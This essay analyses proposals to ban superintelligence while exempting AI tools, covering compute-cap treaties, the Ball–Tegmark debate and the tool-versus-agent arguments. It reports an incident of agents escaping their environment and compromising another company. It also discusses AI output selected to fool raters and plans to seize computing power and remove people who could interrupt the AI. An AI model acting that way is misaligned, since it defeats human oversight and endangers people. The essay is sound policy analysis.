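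Even a medium-sized medical model would be subject to somewhat intrusive oversight. For a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show the agency all its code and training data, get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. To protect health records, Scher and colleagues propose supervised access and a log of who viewed what. Patients may still object to foreign inspectors having access to their files.

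A second exemption concerns research. The treaty restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips, but it permits and encourages "application-specific" research, such as drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. This research must not advance general cognitive capabilities, but officials may be unable to tell in advance whether it will. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began in 2017 as a Google method for machine translation, a specific application, so an official reading the first paper would have had little reason to stop the work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. The treaty would place American and Chinese auditors inside organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted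 research.

Mistakes about what counts as a tool could be dangerous because, under the treaty, development that breaks the training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A country that trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and had no carve-out would legally be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres. Such action would have to be necessary and proportionate, so a strike on a weather model is very unlikely. But the model's purpose would protect it only if officials had accepted that purpose beforehand.

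The treaty also covers the chips that tools run on. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s provide would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. It would affect universities and hospitals, since three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit. Every supercomputer also exceeds it, including those used only to model the climate. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits, since 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

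The treaty places far fewer limits on what people build around an existing model. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes anything that does not change the model's parameters, such as prompting, so a company could apparently take an old chatbot, add a harness and sell it as an agent. The commentary on the research rules is stricter. It also mentions algorithms for running models, so a new type of harness might count as restricted research. Scher and colleagues can tolerate this gap because, as of August 2025, they saw no obvious sign that people could make much progress towards superintelligence by running existing AI. They warn that once running a model could itself cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones. Exempting the use of existing models is therefore reasonable if the treaty is signed early,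 but becomes riskier with each year of delay.

The campaign group ControlAI has published another plan, *A Narrow Path*, which Aguirre describes as more centralized than his own. It would put all frontier development under one international body and use clear categorical prohibitions instead of his graduated restrictions. He says he would endorse it too, but that it needs even more political will. Without graduated restrictions, a tool that officials classed as frontier development could not stay legal by meeting stricter requirements, so more would depend on how they defined that category.

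### Five systems under both proposals

The table applies the two proposals to familiar kinds of system. The tiers follow from Aguirre's tests, though a regulator might judge the borderline cases differently. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. AlphaFold would then have taken about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, based on Aguirre's ratio.

| System | Tier in the five-tier scheme | Draft treaty: using an existing version | Draft treaty: training a new version |
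|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | RT-1 | Legal | Free below 10^22 FLOP |
| Self-driving car | RT-1, or RT-2 if it drives as well as an expert | Legal | Free below 10^22; eligible for a carve-out above that |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | RT-1 | Legal | Illegal at its original size |
| Passive reasoning model of expert ability | RT-2, or RT-3 if it is easy to turn into an agent | Legal | Illegal above 10^24 |
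| Coding agent of 2026 | RT-3, or RT-4 if it exceeds a cap | Legal if the model predates the treaty | Illegal above 10^24 |

The coding agent is in RT-3 because it usually runs on a general model. The safe harbour for narrow systems requires a fixed and limited scope. A model that can write any program, read documents and answer questions about law would have trouble meeting that requirement, even if its maker argued that programming is a narrow task.

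Aguirre's scheme follows the idea of a tool fairly closely, placing more requirements on a system the less it resembles one. The treaty mostly restricts systems by date and size. It would allow an agent that runs unsupervised for days if the underlying model was old enough, but forbid a new chatbot of GPT-4's size that only answered questions. The treaty is meant to stop general capability from advancing, and a passive chatbot can advance it as easily as an agent can.

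Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This is half of Aguirre's cap and 500 times the treaty's limit. Under the treaty, repeating that training run on 16 unmonitored H100s would take about 1,000 years. The treaty's limit would also rule out retraining models that used far less computation, such as gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download and which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

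### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

A cap on computation limits systems to about the same ability only while the computation needed to reach that ability stays about the same. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, after *t* years a cap of *C* will allow systems as capable as a cap of *C* × 3^*t* would have allowed at the start.

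After three years, a training run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would then match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods, more than GPT-4 used. After six years, it would match one that takes 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4 used. The rule about chips would weaken at the same rate. After five years, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could do in two years what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods.

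The estimate is uncertain, and it predates reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced later in 2024. An average also hides sudden jumps such as the transformer, which brought almost two years of ordinary progress at once. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 a year for image recognition. At that rate, the treaty's limit would be equivalent to 2.4 × 10^26 after six years instead of 7.3 × 10^26, so slower progress would only delay the problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise assumes that even a cap on training computation below what companies commonly use would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

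Aguirre proposes that an international agency lower the cap to compensate. To cancel out threefold yearly progress, the agency would have to cut it from 10^27 to about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 3.7 × 10^25 after three. The first cut would put the cap below Grok 4's estimated training computation, so products on sale would become illegal unless regulators exempted older models. The cap also applies to specialized tools, so lowering it would restrict the large ones too. Aguirre admits that if the most capable systems improved as fast as image recognition did, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long", and that regulators might then have to judge risk and capability directly.

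The treaty's remedy is the ban on research into better methods. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor those. The ban would also affect tools. A tumour detector runs on the same kinds of chip as a chatbot, so it would miss out on more efficient designs even though research into detecting tumours remained unrestricted. Scher and colleagues do not expect the ban to work perfectly, so the technical agency would test models trained within the limits and lower the limits if those models were more capable than expected. A shorter version of the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published at a conference in 2026, kept both thresholds at their 2025 values.

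Models can also improve after training, since a reasoning model often gives better answers when it computes for longer. Aguirre's caps partly account for this because he counts the computation behind each answer and limits its speed. The treaty does not similarly limit how a legal model is used. Its agency would watch for new prompting methods that made old models much more capable, but would learn about them only after someone had found them.

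### How the limits would end

The conditions for lifting the limits also affect tools, because raising them at all would legalize larger general-purpose models long before it allowed superintelligence. Aguirre would let the international agency raise the cap if doing so were "safe and advisable", and he suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard. He leaves open whether people should eventually build a controllable AGI, or even let machines run the world, but wants a global discussion first. Finke cites a 2023 text of Aguirre's as an example of the view that some levels of AI should never exist, but the 2025 essay is less absolute.

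The treaty has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. They suggest that the conditions for ending it may include a record of several years of solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions appear in the discussion of the treaty, while its articles leave the decision to the Executive Council. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its larger groups of AI chips, so it would lose many of its tools as well as its chance to build superintelligence.

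Treaties are normally vague on this point. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He explains that such criteria are hard to write because they should reflect the real level of risk but also be easy to verify, and these aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but unrelated to risk, and companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race. A panel of experts could follow the risk more closely, but governments might disagree with its judgment and resent losing control. Companies would also work hard to meet the letter of any condition, regardless of its purpose.

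Finke recommends a compromise in which governments would agree on a fixed period and set up a new organization at its start. At the end of the period, the organization would specify when development could safely continue, and the limit would then rise in steps. He would let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that they could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre.

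None of these plans fully adopts the Statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Scher and colleagues include a consensus among their suggestions, and Aguirre wants an inclusive discussion, but neither proposal has a procedure for measuring public support. Under the treaty, the American and Chinese members of the Executive Council could agree to raise the limits without consulting anyone else.

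## The dispute over whether the line can be written into law

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who said that any working ban would look less attractive than the Statement, argued about it with Tegmark on X in October 2025 and on the podcast Doom Debates in November. Ball had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a senior policy adviser at the White House, and had since joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He thinks that a ban based on a legal definition of superintelligence would also forbid machines that people want. Tegmark replied that the law doesn't have to define superintelligence at all, and if he is right, it doesn't have to define tools either.

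### The exchange on X

According to Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange, Ball thought that stopping everyone from building superintelligence would take a global organization with almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. That misreads the text, which restricts nothing below superintelligence. Mowshowitz also points out that Krishnan does not expect even AGI soon, so by his own timeline the ban would stop nothing for years. Krishnan's objection is stronger if he means enforcement. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, would prevent superintelligence by forbidding new models of GPT-4's size, which would end much of what companies now call AI progress.

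Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended statements of intent that have no mechanism, arguing that people can first show that they share an aim and then come up with plans. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about the form a ban would take, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Ball partly accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said that people should never build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part worried him because he did not see how research could continue under it.

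This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement. He had assumed that the condition was there to make it more acceptable to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban. Still, the objection makes sense, because a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, requires somebody to show that superintelligence is safe, and that person may need permission to work on the forbidden system.

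Tegmark compared the Statement to early opposition to child labour, saying that people rightly called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence. The comparison works as a defence of the Statement as a political demand, but it is less helpful to someone drafting the law. Legislators could define a child by choosing an age, which an inspector can check, and a limit of 15 would work much like a limit of 16. Nobody has a similar scale for intelligence, and small changes in the wording could decide whether the most useful general-purpose systems are legal.

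Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He expected a reasonable version of this rule to have little effect on AI development over the next few years. But the rule would also forbid projects that might not produce superintelligence. If officials treated a 5% chance as substantial, they would stop projects with a 95% chance of producing something else, perhaps a very good tool.

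### Ball's case against a ban

In the debate Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball argued that governments regulate aircraft and medicines through laws, so a ban on superintelligence would need a legal definition. He expected any definition to forbid things that people would want. He described a hypothetical AI system that has largely solved mathematics and has advanced many sciences by a century's worth of work in five or ten years. It writes code and reasons about law better than any human, and it speeds up AI research because it can do computer science experiments. Ball guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. He predicted that legislators would in practice ban a generation of models, for instance allowing GPT-6 but forbidding GPT-7 because it seemed too frightening.

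Ball then argued that researchers can find out whether superintelligence is safe only by building it, or at least big parts of it, and testing it in a confined setting. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do so. Ball considers that group's monopoly, perhaps held by a global cartel of governments, dangerous too. His worst case is a society in which a few people control the technology and a large underclass has little power over its own life.

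The claim about research is the weakest part of this argument. Simeon, a participant in the exchange on X, argued that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a sufficiently low risk instead. Researchers can also learn much from weaker systems. If what they learn is enough, nobody has to build the forbidden system to lift the ban. If it isn't, Ball is right, and scientists could never reach the consensus the Statement requires while everyone obeyed the ban.

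Ball's worry about monopoly is well founded, because some supporters of a ban would deliberately choose something close to what he fears. Scher and colleagues suggest a single AI project under global monitoring as one of the conditions under which their proposed halt might end.

### Is Ball's system a tool?

Ball's system would probably be legal under the Statement's wording, because it could be mediocre at persuasion, negotiation and managing people, none of which he mentions. The looser definition in FLI's press release might well cover it. Ball's example therefore shows how little a legislator would have to loosen the Statement's definition to forbid something valuable, but it doesn't refute the definition itself.

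The system is not clearly a tool either, because Ball did not specify how independently it would act. If it only answered mathematicians' questions, it would be passive and so would not have all three of the properties Aguirre counts. If it planned and ran its own AI experiments for weeks, it would have all three. It would also be helping to build better AI, which is one of the things Aguirre most wants to stop.

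He returned to the example later in the debate, calling it GPT-7, and asked how such a model could fail to be superintelligent, though he granted that it was not what Bostrom had meant. He may think GPT-7 harmless because he expects less of superintelligence than Bostrom did. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, written by a critic, interprets one of his later essays this way. Someone who expects more might want to forbid GPT-7 precisely because it speeds up AI research.

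In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write the definition when they proposed a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they define it as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that people could easily modify to reach that level. They also include any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

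This definition largely bears out Ball's prediction. It would forbid his mathematician, and arguably the passive expert chatbots that Aguirre welcomes, because a system only has to match humans across a broad range of tasks. Harmless systems would not be exempt, since meeting either half of the definition is enough. The sponsors have also described the bill differently. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, in Common Dreams, quotes a version in which superintelligence "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The first definition would ban a system that equalled people at many tasks but surpassed them at few, while the second would allow it.

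The difference matters because some violations of the bill would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The bill has little chance in the current Congress.

### An "FDA for AI"

Tegmark said in the debate that the law would be quite easy to write if it left superintelligence undefined. He would create a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. If plausible experts thought a system could cause harm, its developer would have to show that the harms were acceptably small. Independent experts with no money at stake would weigh the harms against the benefits. For a very powerful system, the developer might have to show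 that people could control it and that it would not overthrow the American government.

He explained the idea with thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. He said a rule against medicines with that particular effect would be foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys or the brain. It is better to make companies measure all the side effects in trials, including ones nobody expected. Similarly, a law on AI would not have to predict how a superintelligence might cause a disaster.

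Thalidomide injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. Tegmark was wrong to say it had injured more than 100,000 American babies, but the true history supports his argument better than his version does. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first refused. The law allowed her to refuse because she found the company's evidence of safety inadequate.

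His other example was the nuclear reactor. According to Tegmark, a company can choose its own design, but before it starts building it must calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is below one in 10,000 years. In *The Hopium Wars* he had put the limit at one in a million per year, which is a hundred times stricter, so his figures are not a reliable guide to nuclear law. The comparison has the same weakness as his jet engine example, because there is no agreed list of failures for a general-purpose AI model.

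Tegmark accepts that nobody could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, and that is the result he wants. He would sort AI into risk classes, as regulators do with drugs, with very light requirements for translation software and much stricter ones for a leading system for designing DNA. Companies would keep building medical tools and self-driving cars, while superintelligence might have to wait 20 years.

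### Ball's objections to the regulator

Ball replied that regulators don't ask anyone to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, requires positive statements about an aircraft's parts and how the manufacturer manages risk, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. One such statement is that the metal in a turbine meets a certain standard. Tegmark agreed, but said that the government ultimately wants a simple number, such as the average flying time before a failure. Ball asked what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything.

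Ball also expected the regulator's responsibilities to grow. A general-purpose system affects many industries, so people would soon want the regulator to consider jobs and other social effects as well as catastrophes. Companies and professions threatened by the technology could then use the approval process as a "cudgel" to block it. Ball imagined a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support the law, but it would not worry him much, because he thought the justices would unanimously clear GPT-7. A panel that included union representatives and had to consider job losses might reject the same model.

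Tegmark agreed that approval could become very political. He said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement, that before launch companies make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. This narrow mandate would give incumbents less to exploit. It would not solve the measurement problem, because a company would still have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

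Ball also had doubts about the FDA itself. He argued that its trials measure average results in large groups of patients, although cancers differ from person to person and may need individual treatments. This approach is hard to change, he said, because an industry has grown up around it. Nathan Labenz, who signed the Statement, says in his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of the debate, that he does not love the idea of an FDA for AI. He thinks the popularity of the comparison supports Ball's view that turning the Statement into policy will be difficult.

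Ball did not want AI to stay unregulated forever. He preferred liability, standards based on experience, and controls at particular points in the physical world, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In 2024 he had opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, partly because he was not convinced that larger models would soon help people make biological weapons. A year later he supported a narrower bill, SB 53. In between, OpenAI had released o1, whose ability to reason persuaded him that the danger was more plausible.

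This approach depends on having time to learn. Ball admitted that liability works badly for catastrophes, since a company cannot pay damages of $100 trillion. Asked by Tegmark when general safety standards would arrive, he said they would come gradually, over a decade or more, and maybe after superintelligence. That would be too late if a single failure were irreversible. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without regulation. Shapira sees this gap as the real source of their disagreement. The gap explains why they would accept such different tradeoffs, but a legislator who agreed with Tegmark about the danger would still have to decide which systems the law covers.

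Ball has since moved somewhat towards slowing down. By the summer of 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and he signed an open letter from AI company employees calling for the ability to pace frontier development, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He could consistently support that and still think a statutory ban on superintelligence is unworkable.

### What would happen to the exemption

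If Tegmark's regulator existed, the law would not distinguish between tools and superintelligence. An expert chatbot would be legal if its maker's evidence satisfied the reviewers. A superintelligence could also pass if somebody found a convincing way to control it, even if most of the public opposed it, because drug regulators do not ask for public buy-in. A narrow medical program could fail. The exemption for tools would cover whatever the regulator approved, so FLI's promise that people would keep their AI tools would be a forecast of the regulator's decisions. At the end of the debate, Ball remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself.

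Drafters would still need some definitions, because the law has to specify who must apply for approval and how strict the review should be. Ball gave the example of Lumina, a company that released genetically engineered bacteria, meant to prevent tooth decay, without consulting the FDA. He said this was possible because the statute classed the bacteria as probiotics. An AI company would have the same incentive to get its product into a lightly regulated class, such as one for "tools".

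Licensing release also differs from prohibiting development. A regulator like the FDA would let a company build a superintelligence and use it internally, for instance to do AI research, as long as the company did not release it. The Statement would forbid building it. Tegmark moved between the two policies in the debate. His light requirement applied before launch, but he also wanted nobody to be allowed to build superintelligence until people could control it.

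The reactor is a better model than the drug for the second policy, because a reactor needs approval before construction. A recent incident suggests that internal use matters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A rule that applied only to sales or public release would not have covered agents that OpenAI was running itself.

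American proposals have mostly focused on the release of AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems for government testing before deployment. Officials would test for weaponization and loss of control, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The requirement would apply above a computation threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Sanders and Casar would regulate both development and release. They would ban the development of superintelligence, pause other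 advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place, and then require approval before deployment.

### Capability, computation or use

Legal scholars have found problems with every obvious way of drawing the line. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) defines superintelligence by capability, as AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities. This works for an article about how superintelligence would change the legal system, but a court would need to know which tasks count and what "generally" means. The definition also refers to agents, so it might leave out a superhuman system that only answered questions, even though the Statement would ban such a system.

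*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on whether AI could become a legal person, discusses the Statement and is sceptical of prohibition because it seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or abroad. The article adds that a legal threshold based on likeness to a human mind is hard to define in computational terms. This objection only partly applies to the Statement, whose definition concerns performance. Examiners can test whether a machine writes better programs than people without deciding whether its mind resembles a human one.

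A capability can also be too dangerous to test. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition would not cover Ball's mathematician unless it could do this. But no inspector could safely have a system demonstrate that ability, so the treaty relies on limits on computation and a presumption about anyone who breaks them. The second half of Sanders and Casar's definition cannot be safely tested either.

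A legislator could not simply borrow a definition from existing law to separate narrow tools from general systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 58% of the instruments it examined impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Only five of the 20 binding instruments contain a definition. Most existing definitions describe what a model produces, such as text or images, rather than what it is capable of, and few deal with generality.

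A computation threshold is easier to write into a statute. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden administration's executive order, which Trump has since revoked, set one at 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a standard way to decide who must comply with a law, but an imperfect one, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides developers into two groups. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using computation as an initial filter to find models that need closer evaluation, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the purpose of thresholds similarly.

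A compute threshold works less well as the boundary of a criminal ban than as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that developers might avoid a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning. A fixed threshold also covers more systems over time, since the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest model is at a tenth of the threshold today would cross it in about 20 months. Some of the models above the threshold would be harmless tools by any of the advocates' definitions.

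Ball would mostly regulate use. He pointed out that health inspectors regulate restaurants, but not the computers that restaurants use to order ham. Regulating use suits FLI's tools for specific problems. But customers choose how to use a general-purpose model after the developer has finished training it, and a ban on development has to apply before then.

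## Theoretical arguments on whether a tool can stay a tool

A law that exempts AI tools depends on the assumption that a tool will still be a tool after its developer improves it and its customers connect it to other software. People who study AI risk argued about that assumption for more than a decade before the Statement. Most of them were thinking of machines far more capable than any that existed, which makes their arguments hard to check but directly relevant to a ban on superintelligence.

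### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

The term "tool AI" apparently comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was considering whether to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). The institute wanted to work out how to give a vastly superhuman AI goals that fit human values. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster from such an AI above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked the argument for its safety. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

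Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, choose another route or ignore the advice. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action *A* would maximize some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. They differ only in the next instruction, which has a tool report *A*, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and has an agent carry *A* out. Karnofsky believed that in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. Because a tool has no instruction to bring *P* about, he saw no reason to expect it to deceive the person reading its report.

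This definition does not limit how capable a tool can be. Karnofsky wanted a general tool that would give better answers than people, and he thought it could even improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. The 2025 advocates kept his term "tool", but the Statement would ban such a machine once it became a superintelligence, even if it only produced reports.

Karnofsky also considered that programmers might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that people so reckless would ignore safety theory too, and that the right response was security measures to stop anyone from launching unsafe agents. His proposal therefore needed something like a prohibition, though on unsafe agents rather than on superintelligence as such.

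Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the next month. His main objection was that programmers would have to specify what makes a report good, which is harder than saying in English that a program should show people its plan. A chess program's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, which nobody can read. A machine might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and its users might be unable to verify even how the protein folds. If programmers respond by rewarding reports that people understand or like, the machine will select its output for its effect on people, which is what Karnofsky had hoped to avoid.

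The forum post *Tools versus agents* gives an extreme example in which a summary of a plan counts as good if people in the future would agree it was good. A plan to kill everyone, summarized as "cure all humans", could then rank at the top because nobody would be left to disagree.

The objection hardly affects Google Maps, which displays routes using rules that people wrote in advance. It is more relevant to chatbots, because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay that he has since updated, notes that raters are easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong, or that they lack the knowledge to check. Even a chatbot that never takes an action may therefore use wording that was selected because it convinced raters. Karnofsky's reason for trusting a tool's reports is weaker for such a chatbot, though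 this does not show that the chatbot is scheming.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a machine could answer hard questions without goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, quotes his older argument that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", for instance to plan which knowledge to acquire. That seems right if something as modest as finding the most informative article to read next counts as a goal. But such a goal need not extend to anything outside the answer, and much of the later debate is about whether it would.

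He did not claim that tool AI was impossible. He accepted that leaving out self-modification would remove part of the problem, but thought the rest would need the same specialists. He also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. A car's stability control acts without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders without anyone approving each one. People notice the programs that offer them a choice because those are the ones they interact with.

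### Bostrom on the search for a plan

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts more weight on how the machine finds a plan than on who carries it out. If a programmer specifies only a formal test of success and the machine searches for anything that passes, it may find a plan that passes but ruins something the test left out. A person who follows that plan will do the same damage as a machine would, so human execution helps only if the person notices the flaw. A driver will usually notice a bad route, but an engineer might not notice that a new industrial process, safe for its first nine years, will poison the groundwater in its tenth.

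The search itself could also be dangerous. In passages that Gwern reproduces, Bostrom describes software that plans its own work, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Its plan might begin with acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Bostrom expected such plans only when "the software’s cognitive abilities reach a sufficiently high level". At that level he would prefer a machine openly designed as an agent, because its programmers could more easily see which criteria determined its output.

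A program can carry out such a plan only if it can act while it searches. Karnofsky's tool had no way to do this, or almost none. It treated its data as fixed, and if more data would help, its report noted this and left the decision to people. A program confined in this way cannot rent a computer. Many modern research assistants, however, search the web and run code before they answer, so a legislator who exempted passive systems would have to specify whether these assistants still qualified.

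The post *Tools want to become agents* describes how a confined tool could produce an agent without deception. A good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, including the tool itself, which may be unusually capable. An honest answer to "How can I achieve this most effectively?" might then be to put the AI in charge. The owner would still have to agree, but owners often need no such advice, because a programmer can add a harness to a passive model that lets it act.

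Bostrom's argument supports basing the Statement's ban on capability, because it suggests that passivity would be a weak safeguard in a machine with superhuman planning ability. It also makes the gap in the Statement's definition more worrying, since a machine that was very good at devising dangerous plans could fall outside the ban if it were mediocre at other tasks.

Bostrom also worried about misuse, which no test of control would detect. An oracle that worked exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, and the operator might use it badly. He suggested designing an oracle to refuse questions if it predicted that answering them would be catastrophic. Such an oracle would partly decide how its owner could use it, which departs from the idea of a tool as something that simply serves its user.

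### The economic case for agents

Gwern argues that agents will displace tools, partly because customers want results and value advice only as a means to get them. People use Google Maps because they want to arrive somewhere, and most would be happy not to drive at all. This argument would hold even if tools and agents were equally intelligent.

Speed is the simplest reason. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest step limits how much a process gains from improvements elsewhere. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a trading system can never run more than twice as fast if a person accounts for half the delay in its decisions.

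The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the software improves. If a job needs nine hours of computation and one hour of human review, dropping the review saves a tenth of the time, which may not be worth the risk. If the software becomes 100 times faster and the review still takes an hour, the job takes about 65 minutes with the review and just over five without it. Dropping the review then makes the job about twelve times faster.

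People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players used chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Reviewers who rarely need to intervene also lose the skill to do so. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking.

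Neither argument shows that removing people is safe. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour when its software malfunctioned. Gwern uses the case to illustrate the danger of speed, arguing that no firm in that business could have many human checks and stay profitable, so when something went wrong it was hard for anyone to step in before the losses mounted.

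Chess is also a favourable case for machines. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so everyone can tell when human advice stops helping. A hospital that lets software choose treatments may not find out for years whether its doctors' corrections improved outcomes.

Gwern concedes that legal regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them would always remain. His economic claim is therefore a prediction about incentives, and a law requiring human approval could counteract those incentives if competitors also had to obey it. The Statement contains no such requirement, so the competition he describes would take place among exempt systems. Armies are harder to regulate than companies because rival armies have no common regulator.

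### The technical case for agents

Gwern argues on technical grounds that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. Learning and reasoning involve many decisions, such as which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run. A system that makes these decisions well should learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever data it receives.

The gain can be very large. Gwern cites results on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. On a toy problem, this reduces the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose a program has to find a substance's melting point, between 0 and 100 degrees, to within one degree. If it picks test temperatures at random, it needs on the order of 100 results. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only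 seven, because each test halves the range and 2^7 is 128. For an accuracy of a hundredth of a degree, it needs about 10,000 random tests or 14 chosen ones. Few real problems are this simple, but choosing data often helps.

AlphaGo is a more realistic example. DeepMind first trained its networks to predict the moves in records of human games. The program then played against itself and explored positions that never appeared in those records. Gwern credits this second stage with raising it from professional to superhuman strength. A model trained only on human games can also respond badly to terrible moves, because good players avoid them and their games contain no examples of how to respond. Gaps like this can also make a tool unsafe, since it may fail badly outside routine use.

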